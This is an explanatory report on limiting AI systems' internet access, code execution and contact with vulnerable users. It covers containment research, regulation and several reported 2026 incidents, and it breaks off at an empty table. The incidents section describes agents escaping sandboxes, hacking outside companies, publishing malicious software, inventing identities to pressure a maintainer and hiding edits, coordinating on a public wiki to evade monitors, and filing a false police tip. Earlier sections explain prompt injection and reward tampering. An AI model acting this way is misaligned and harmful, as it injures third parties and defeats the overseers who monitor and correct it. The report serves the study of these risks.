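# Restricting AI Systems' Access to the Internet, to Self-Improving Code and to Vulnerable Users

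## What are the three restrictions, and where did they come from?

Researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed three restrictions on AI systems: keep them off the open internet, stop them writing and running code that could improve AI, and limit their contact with children and people in mental distress. At the end of 2026, the internet restriction is in place in some laboratories but few products. In October, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its frontier (most advanced) models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut live web access from its internal tests the same month, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The restriction on code has largely lapsed.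 AI systems write software for the companies that build them, and those companies control where the software runs and who monitors it. Restrictions on contact with children and distressed people are patchy, and are mostly age limits that some companies and legislatures have set for some chatbots.

### What a system can reach, and when

A language model is a very large set of numbers, fitted to a mass of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. By itself it can't open a web page or delete a file. To let it do such things, engineers put a program around it that treats some of its output as requests. For example, the model may produce a request to fetch a web page or run some code. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Engineers call this tool use. An agent is a system that repeats this process many times while working on one task,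 such as fixing a bug or booking a flight.

A system's access, meaning what it can connect to or has permission to do, is separate from the model's capability, meaning what it could do if given the means. The same model can run in a plain chat window in one product and work inside a user's email account in another.

Developers who let a model run code usually confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. The isolation is rarely complete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test the hacking skills of the company's models to use a sandbox with no internet access beyond the connection needed to reach the model, which runs on servers elsewhere. An air gap is stricter because the computer has no network connection to the outside world at all.

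An offline cache, a store of copied web pages that a model can search without contacting the real sites, is a middle option between live access and no access. It lets the model read pages but not send anything, such as a completed form or an order for goods, as it could over a live connection. Kitson (2026) explained in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI chose a cache for training. OpenAI also offers a similar arrangement to some customers. Search Engine Roundtable described an "offline web search" setting for eligible ChatGPT workspaces, which draws on pages that OpenAI has already stored.

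The stage at which a restriction applies matters a good deal. In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict text from a stored collection, which needs no live connection. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well. Many of those tasks now involve tools, so an unfinished model may be running code and fetching web pages long before customers use it.

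Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do or tends to do. Testers often switch off some of the model's safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and instructions that developers place around it to block harmful behaviour. They do this because if a filter stops an attack, they can't see whether the model could have carried it out. Deployment means releasing the model to users with the safeguards back on. For example, Anthropic runs programs that screen inputs and outputs for hacking in real time on its generally released models, but gives its cybersecurity testers versions with less screening.

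This helps to explain why companies in 2026 took the web away from models in the laboratory but left it in their products. The laboratory model is often newer and more capable than the one on sale, and has fewer safeguards. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It later restored code execution through a narrower and more secure path. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that the pause covered only some aspects of training and that customer-facing products were handled separately.

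At the end of August, Anthropic made "no internet" the default for cybersecurity evaluations, and in October it extended this to all its evaluations, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Both companies present the October measures as provisional. Anthropic's lasts until it can guarantee control of its agents, and OpenAI's until it has stronger security. Kitson adds that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, since some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

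### Machines that design machines, and boxes to keep them in

The worry behind the restriction on self-improving code goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage in his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems making better AI systems, which then do the same faster.

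Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In that passage he left the problem of control for the machine to solve and did not propose a box.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered confinement in 1993 and rejected it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a thin data link to captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that, over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful" advice that would incidentally set the prisoner free. He concluded that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". Later researchers felt obliged to respond to this claim, including Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*.

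Two papers in 2012 turned the thought experiment into a research problem. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined what they called an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They reviewed ways to control one and judged that it might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew on computer security, where Butler Lampson had in 1973 posed the "confinement problem" of how to stop ordinary programs leaking data. According to a summary by Babcock and colleagues, Yampolskiy's paper graded communication channels by how much information passes through them, proposed a class of safe questions, and set out a protocol meant to stop an AI hiding messages in innocent-looking answers. Grading the channels made isolation a matter of degree, since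 an AI can convey less in a yes or no than in a page of prose.

Yampolskiy then wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) with James Babcock and Janos Kramar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The paper begins by arguing that careful developers would want to test such a system before using it, but that testing might be unsafe because a system with the wrong goals would have reason to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into doing something dangerous.

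The 2017 guidelines explain why anyone would expect this by citing the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced AI the same few subgoals. A system that stays switched on and acquires more computers will do better at nearly anything, so it would tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its designers had asked for. Babcock and colleagues called for light, medium and heavy grades of containment, the heaviest of which would keep an AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate its reader. They considered an air gap insufficient on its own, because a system disconnected from the internet could still falsify the tests or interfere with the monitors. They also foresaw that a researcher frustrated by an awkward container might disable some vital part of it to get on with the work.

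All of this was theoretical, since nobody then had a system that needed containing. The 2017 paper grants that the drives thesis could be false but uses it as an upper bound on how hard the problem might be. It presents containment as a way to study an AI safely until developers can give it better properties, not as a long-term solution. One such property is corrigibility, a disposition to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them. The paper doesn't propose keeping a finished and trustworthy system contained. The October 2026 decisions, with isolation during training and testing, come close to what it proposes.

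### Tegmark's list

The best-known statement of the restrictions is blunter. Tegmark teaches at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. His TIME essay followed on 25 April. In it Tegmark offered a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI, which he described as the conventional past wisdom on how to avoid an intelligence explosion. It has four entries, each with a reason:

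- Don't teach it to code, because that "facilitates recursive self-improvement".
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and nothing about how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, the interface through which outside programmers build a model into their own software, because criminals could do the same.
- Don't start an arms race, because a race rewards speed over safety.

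Industry, he wrote, had broken every one of these rules.

Tegmark had given a looser version twelve days earlier on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an interview listed as 13 April (Fridman, 2023, *The Case for Halting AI Development*). In a transcript of the relevant clip, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he objects to letting an AI go to websites, download things on its own and talk to people. That objection concerns what an AI would do on the internet, while the essay's concerns what it would learn there. An offline cache addresses the podcast objection but does almost nothing about the essay's, because a model can learn about manipulation just as well from a stored page as from a live one.

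Tegmark cites nobody to show that the list was conventional wisdom. The containment papers support the entry on the internet, at least for systems under test. The entry on code is harder to find in them. Babcock and colleagues thought that the possibility of recursive self-improvement made an AI's ability to modify itself especially important "to monitor and control", which is a much weaker restriction than never teaching it to program. The entries on the API and the arms race concern human misuse and commercial pressure, and would apply even to a model with no aims of its own.

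On the podcast Tegmark also offered advice he credited to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. According to Tegmark, Russell had argued for some time that nobody should teach an AI anything about humans, above all about human psychology and how to manipulate people. An AI could learn whatever it needed to cure cancer, but it shouldn't read Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. This is Tegmark's paraphrase in conversation, and Russell might put it more carefully. Taken literally, the advice came too late, because developers already trained language models on vast collections of human writing, including writing about psychology. As an example of the damage, Tegmark cited an older technology, social media recommendation algorithms, which he said kept people looking at their screens most reliably by making them angry.

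### Children and people in distress

The restriction on vulnerable users limits which people a system talks to. It came from child protection and the regulation of medicine, unlike Russell's advice, which limits what a system knows about people.

Child-protection rules for online services predate today's chatbots by decades. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. This is largely why 13 became the usual minimum age in the terms of online services. Companies inherited that age limit when they began to sell companion chatbots, which are designed for a continuing personal relationship. But lawmakers had chosen it for a law about data collection, which didn't address how a long friendship with a machine might affect a child.

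Medical regulators look first at what a maker claims its product does. In the United States, a company that sells software to treat depression generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration that the software is safe and works as claimed. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot makes no such claim and mostly avoids this requirement, even if depressed users ask the chatbot the same questions. The moral objection to computers acting as therapists is older than these rules. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and in the following decade he argued that computers should not do therapy even if they could.

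None of this requires a powerful AI with plans of its own. ELIZA was a simple program with no goals. The containment writers feared what a system might do to the world once it got out, whereas child protection and medical law deal with what an ordinary product does to the person using it. The practical difficulties also differ. An engineer can cut a network connection without knowing anything about the user, but a limit on children depends on checking or estimating the user's age (age assurance), and no document shows that an adult is in crisis.

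### How products got the web and a code interpreter

Developers dropped the restrictions on code and the web gradually and, at first, cautiously. In June 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model and suggested code for a human to check and run. OpenAI's researchers tested Codex by running its programs in a sandbox behind a firewall. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by querying a search engine, following links and quoting what it found. OpenAI acknowledged that this access could have side effects, but judged GPT-3 nowhere near capable enough to exploit those effects dangerously. It said the risk would grow with capability.

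ChatGPT followed on 23 March 2023, when it was connected to the internet, according to a newsletter by the actor George Takei about Tegmark's list (*Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*). OpenAI announced "plugins" that day, including a web browser and a code interpreter, at first for a small group of users. Paying subscribers got browsing in May and the code interpreter in July. Tegmark's podcast appearance came three weeks after the announcement, which is why he kept saying "oops, we've done that". By then, Takei notes, Shopify, Snapchat and Duolingo had also used the public API to add OpenAI's technology to their products. An anonymous user had also built "Chaos GPT", an agent instructed to be destructive and power-hungry, which searched online for the most destructive weapons. It seems to have achieved nothing beyond publicity, but it showed how soon after a capable model's release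 somebody gave it tools and a hostile goal.

The next products could take actions as well as read. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser for the user. A month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs on a programmer's computer. In 2026 companies released personal agents that send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had expected something like this. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they recall sceptics assuring them that nobody would be foolish enough to let an advanced AI loose. They replied that an AI which cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that any channel that makes it useful also lets it do harm. Companies connected their AIs to the internet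 before the argument was settled, because an AI that reads email and searches the web makes more money than one that can't, and a company that held back would lose ground to its competitors. Tegmark blames the same competition. When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the supplement, they could say that AIs had no internet access during training, but by October 2026 OpenAI had such access that it could switch off.

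The case for opening up was not only commercial. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Fridman describes to Tegmark a position he attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that developers should release models early and often while they are still fairly weak, learn from what happens, and stop when signs of human-level ability appear. Tegmark replied that developers had already done what safety researchers considered most dangerous. The argument for early release also depends on somebody recognising when to stop and being willing to do it. OpenAI did stop some training in August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems.

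## Does access create a risk that the model itself does not?

OpenAI's response to the July break-in dealt largely with what its models could access. This makes sense only if access adds danger beyond the model's own flaws. The obvious objection is that a trustworthy model could browse the web without hurting anyone, so the fault must lie in the model.

The objection is right about most scenarios, in which access only determines how much damage a fault in the model can do. But access can also be part of the cause of harm. Instructions planted in a web page can misdirect a well-aligned model, and an ordinary conversation can hurt a person in crisis.

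### Attempt, ability and reach

Before an AI agent can harm someone by its actions, three things have to happen. It has to attempt something harmful, perhaps because of a flaw in its training or because a user asked it to. It has to be able to carry out the attempt, given the means. And its access has to let it reach a target. The expected number of harms is a product:

harms = tasks × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt would succeed with open access × chance that it gets past the restrictions

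Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent carries out a million tasks and 1 in 10,000 leads to an attempt to cause harm, or 100 attempts in all. If half of these would succeed under open access, the expected number of harms is 50. If isolation prevents 99 in 100 of those harms, the expected number falls to 0.5.

The developer could get the same hundredfold reduction by making attempts a hundred times rarer. If any factor is zero, the product is zero whatever the others are, so the formula alone gives no reason to call one of them the real cause.

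The risk also depends on how many tasks the system performs. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) imagined asking a very powerful AI only 1,000 questions, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error each time. The chance of avoiding any such error is about 90%, and he concluded that a rarely used system doesn't need infinitely strong safety. At the same error rate, a product that handles a million requests should produce about a hundred such errors.

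### A more capable model gets more out of the same access

The calculation above treats each factor as if it could change without affecting the others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the next model is more capable, so that 9 in 10 attempts would succeed, and is also better at finding gaps, so that the same isolation stops only 80 in 100. With open access, harms rise from 50 to 90. With isolation, they rise from 0.5 to 18, which is 36 times as many. A developer who assumed that isolation still stopped 99 in 100 would have expected 0.9.

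The best vocabulary for this comes from a 2023 paper by researchers at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the term "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as internet access. They then distinguish three senses of capability:

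- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if someone gave it any affordances at all.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

For example, addition is a reachable capability for a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find an online calculator. The example is dated, but the distinction still matters because a list of a system's current permissions describes only its contextual capabilities.

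Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other. For example, a developer can give a weak model more access than a strong one. But they expect the two to become correlated in very capable systems, because these systems are more attractive to thieves and may be able to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Even a system that can only communicate with researchers through a terminal might persuade them to connect it to the internet.

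Access can also increase capability. Turchin counts internet access as part of an AI's general knowledge of the world, and thinks strength in one area, such as knowledge, can make up for weakness in another, such as problem-solving. Switching on web search therefore gives a model more places to act and also makes it better at many tasks, including harmful ones.

### How existing frameworks treat access

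The *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, lists access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions as conditions for major harm. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, called them "choke points" where governments could intervene.

Bengio used "access" to mean which people and organisations may use a powerful AI, and compared this to the small number of people allowed to fly passenger jets. He put what the AI itself can reach under "scope of actions", which covers its ability to cause harm directly, for example through the internet, or indirectly through people. He recommended limiting the ability of highly capable systems to act through the internet or specialised tools. He also noted that an AI controlling powerful weapons can do much more damage than one controlling a building's heating. What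 an AI can reach therefore affects how bad a harm is as well as how likely it is, but the three-factor product leaves out severity because it counts every harm as equal.

Sharkey and colleagues recommended an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, so connecting an old model to the web would require a new audit even if nobody had retrained it. They thought affordances were a better guide to risk than whether a model was in training or deployment, because a model that trains on live interactions can affect the real world before its release. The October 2026 restrictions on training and testing fit that reasoning.

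European law also treats access as partly separate from the model itself. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* states that systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most advanced models) grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools also affect the risk. The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives more detail, dividing the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do), and a third group of affordances and other factors. The ability to use tools is in the first group, while access to tools and computing power is in the third, along with the number of users and the vulnerability of the environment the model may affect.

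The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats a model with different tools as a different version, and companies that sign it agree to test a model with tool access similar to what they expect it to have in actual use. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

The three frameworks correspond roughly as follows:

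| Framework | Attempt | Ability | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio | Misalignment; access (who may use the AI) | Raw intellectual power | Scope of actions |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Propensities | Absolute capabilities | Available affordances |
| European Commission code | Propensities | Capabilities | Affordances and other sources |

None of this shows that access is dangerous without a capable model. The code leaves the question open, because it defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to it "alone or in combination with other factors". The Act is stricter. It requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a less capable model with many connections would normally fall outside the definition. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the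 Commission can designate further models on criteria such as number of users or access to tools, if their impact matches that of the most advanced ones.

In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the code's first draft, Hugging Face warned that looking only at the model, without its context, could lead developers to mishandle some of the risks with the most evidence.

### What the internet adds

A model in a sealed sandbox can damage only what the developer put there, while a live internet connection exposes other people's computers and accounts, whose owners never agreed to take part in the developer's experiment. In October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited cases from that summer of AI agents escaping their environment, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

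Internet access also exposes an AI system to instructions from strangers. In a prompt injection, the system mistakes text in a web page or file for instructions. An assistant that would never decide on its own to send a user's private documents to a stranger might do so after reading a web page that contains such an instruction. Access increases the number of attempted attacks as well as the number of targets.

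A model immune to such tricks could browse safely, so a sceptic can rightly say that the fault lies in the model. But until such a model exists, internet access gives attackers a way to exploit that fault. An offline cache removes only part of the problem, because a stored page can still contain planted text.

### What running code adds

Most tools do one job. A calendar tool can add and delete appointments, so its designer can list nearly everything that might go wrong. A tool that runs code can do almost anything the computer permits, so a developer who gives it to a model can't list in advance what the model may do. Letting the model write code but not run it is a much smaller change, because a person still has to decide to use the program.

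A model without network access could still attack the computer it runs on. Bengio returned to this risk in a later paper with colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The computer may also store the scores the model earns in reinforcement learning. A sufficiently capable model that took control of the computer could give itself top scores without doing the work. The paper cites experiments in which existing models did weak versions of this in situations researchers had set up for the purpose.

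Code may also allow recursive self-improvement, which could change each new model's tendency to attempt harm as well as its ability to cause it. This doesn't require the model to access outside computers, so an internet restriction would not stop it if the developer carried the code from one project to the next.

Still, the case for treating access to self-improving code as a separate risk is weaker than the case for treating internet access as one. The European code of practice classes self-improvement and the automation of AI research as capabilities, and only the tools and computing power they need as affordances. That seems right, because a model that is brilliant at AI research but can't run experiments can still give good ideas to people who can.

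### Web access and code together

A model with only a browser visits pages one at a time and can do what they allow. A model that can only run code can automate any amount of work, but only inside its sandbox. A model with both can write a program that contacts thousands of sites and adjusts to the replies, or download software that nobody chose to install. It can also turn an instruction planted on a web page into a program and run it. A reviewer who considered the two permissions separately could reasonably approve each and miss most of the danger.

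Bengio's Senate testimony contains an extreme version. He imagined a computer with superhuman programming and hacking skills, an internet connection and a bank account. He argued that nobody could strongly guarantee that such a machine would be unable to copy itself onto other computers, make money by fraud and pay people to carry out tasks. The scenario assumes superhuman skill, so it is not evidence about weaker systems. But it shows how skills and access depend on each other. The connection gives the machine most of its hacking targets, but a machine without hacking skills could use it for little more than reading and sending messages.

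### What vulnerable users add

The three factors fit this case badly because a chatbot can hurt someone without attempting anything harmful, using a tool, or getting past a barrier. For example, the same reply about fasting from the same model can be unremarkable for a healthy adult but dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder.

A better estimate for this case multiplies the number of conversations by the share that involve a vulnerable person and by the share of replies that could hurt such a person. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are a million conversations, that 1 user in 100 is vulnerable and that 1 reply in 1,000 is risky. That gives 10 dangerous exchanges. If the company then markets the same model as a companion for lonely people, and vulnerable users become 1 in 10, the number rises to 100.

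The true figure would probably be higher, because the two shares aren't independent. People in distress raise the subjects on which a bad answer matters most. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, is also most dangerous when the user believes something harmful. The figure here is invented, so evidence is still needed to show how often chatbots actually cause such harm.

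The frameworks only partly cover this case. Sharkey and colleagues count the number of people a system interacts with as an affordance, but they focus on extreme risks. The European code includes public mental health among its examples of what companies should consider, but its category of harmful manipulation concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so it does not clearly cover a single child harmed through months of conversation.

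### Cause or amplifier?

Many people who worry about AI risk would say the focus on access is misplaced. In their view, harm comes either from misalignment, where the model's goals conflict with what people want from it, or from misuse by a person with bad intentions, and access only amplifies the result. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, links loss of control to misalignment in this way. Even the containment researchers accept much of this argument, since Babcock and colleagues proposed isolation only until developers could build a trustworthy system.

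If the risk comes from the model itself, restricting its access leaves the cause in place and may stop working when it matters most. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares current safety methods to a cage built around a bear cub. Nobody knows whether the cage will hold the adult, since nobody has seen one, and people have found ways to defeat every lock tried so far. Isolation can also mislead a developer, because a model that has had no opportunity to do harm will have a clean record even if it would do harm given the chance.

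The usual reply is that governments can regulate an amplifier before anyone has fixed the cause, just as they set speed limits while people still drive carelessly. Babcock and colleagues thought developers very unlikely to get alignment right on the first try, so somebody will have to work with flawed systems in the meantime. Turchin considers alignment the best solution but accepts confinement as an additional defence for systems that are not yet superintelligent. He compares it to a nuclear power station, where operators keep the chain reaction steady and don't rely on the building to contain an explosion. He adds that confinement is only a local solution, because other developers may refuse to use it.

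A stronger reason to restrict access early is that a model's access is far easier to measure than its tendency to cause harm. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a tester can establish that a system has a dangerous capability by eliciting it once, but has to test its tendency to use that capability across a representative range of situations. To be 95% confident that a model attempts harm in fewer than one task in a million, a tester would need about three million independent tasks without a single attempt, and would have to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. An engineer can check a model's existing connections much more quickly, although that check won't reveal connections the model might obtain for itself.

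The view that access only amplifies a danger that already exists fits a misaligned agent on the open internet, or a criminal with a hacking tool. It fits planted instructions less well, and vulnerable users least well. If these last two cases count as alignment failures because an ideal model would ignore the planted text and notice the distressed teenager, then "alignment" covers almost every way a product can go wrong, and the term no longer helps a developer decide what to fix first.

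How long a restriction should last also depends on whether the risk comes from the model or from access itself. If internet access is dangerous mainly because models are unreliable, developers can relax the limits as models become more trustworthy, and should tighten them if capability grows faster than trust. This reasoning doesn't apply to limits on children's use of companion chatbots, because a chatbot that doesn't try to escape, deceive or gain power could still be bad for a lonely thirteen-year-old.

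## What has gone wrong when AI systems reached the internet?

In 2026, AI agents that could reach the internet broke into other organisations' computers, published malicious software, filled a German wiki with notes to each other and sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a murder. The documented damage is modest, but nobody had asked the agents to harm outsiders, and developers often took weeks or months to find out what had happened.

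An AI agent with internet access can cause harm in four main ways. It can act on other people's systems, use public sites to store or exchange messages, follow instructions on a hostile web page, or work for a human attacker.

### Acting on other people's systems

The most serious case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a secret string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software they could reach from inside. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to their exercises. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application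 run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that took part in an outside investigation, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right flag, which they had found by a shortcut. Some had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, and they kept attacking to try to pass that check, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it.

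OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, while the main model involved was still in training, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July heavy agent traffic crashed an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July, describing "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. That was eight weeks after an agent first got online without permission and ten days after agents obtained working credentials for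 Hugging Face accounts.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three sets of break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open.

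In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, although the earliest of the attacks dated from April.

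Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from training and tests, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic already knew about all four before the wider search, although the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* suggests that the search uncovered them.

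Two other companies had the same kind of accident in Irregular's exercises. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after a "misconfiguration" at Irregular, according to *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026). All three developers had hired the same testing firm, so these cases are weaker evidence of how often such mistakes happen across the industry than the number of companies would suggest.

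The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents live internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. It wanted to see what a model could do with the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents.

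That agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI admits that in several cases vigilant people prevented damage that no technical barrier would have stopped.

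An agent can cause trouble without hacking anything. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. Claude wrote in its tip that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

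The police system flagged the message as spam, so no detective followed it up. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic published the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers or got round restrictions on paid data. Claude had also filed visa forms during tests, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

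The police form is in some ways more worrying than the break-ins. A small model made the mistake during a mundane task, and a list of forbidden actions is always liable to miss mistakes of this kind. A tip that looked less like spam could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them at an innocent person.

### Public sites as message boards

An agent usually keeps no memory of a task once it ends. But if it leaves a note on a website, the note remains and other agents can find it. OpenAI concluded from its investigation that unauthorised communication often began when one agent saved a note for its own use and others came across it and replied.

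In May and June, agents apparently built by OpenAI edited DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, while working on a research task that required them to look things up. According to independent researchers quoted in Import AI (2026), the agents were meant to have read-only access but found a way to write anyway. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, found more than 15,000 edits by agents. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) gives a count of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

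The agents swapped answers, along with suggestions for getting out of their sandboxes and avoiding human monitors. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a human moderator was deleting them as spam on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. They noticed the deletions and began making backup copies of pages. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst in July. The researchers think OpenAI staff stepped in, because visitors from addresses tied to OpenAI had looked at the wiki just before.

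OpenAI confirmed the episode only in September, after Reuters had reported it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that the company treats it as a case of misalignment and disputes that it was hacking. That objection seems reasonable, since anyone may edit the wiki. But a volunteer still spent June cleaning up after a company's experiment without knowing whose it was.

Other researchers then found traces of the agents on at least 12 more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) lists some of them. Agents made about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. They requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times. They also used other people's access keys to get figures from an FBI crime-statistics site, though the figures were public.

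The harm to each site was slight, but shared notes pose a larger danger because they let agents build on each other's work. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent stuck on its own exercise could pick up where another had left off, so the group got much further than any one agent would have. OpenAI believes the agents started sharing notes because they had been allowed to work together in training. Agents can also use what another company's agents leave behind. During AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

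### What access the agents were meant to have

The table below groups the cases by the access their operators intended.

| Access intended | Case | Known harm | Who noticed, and when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
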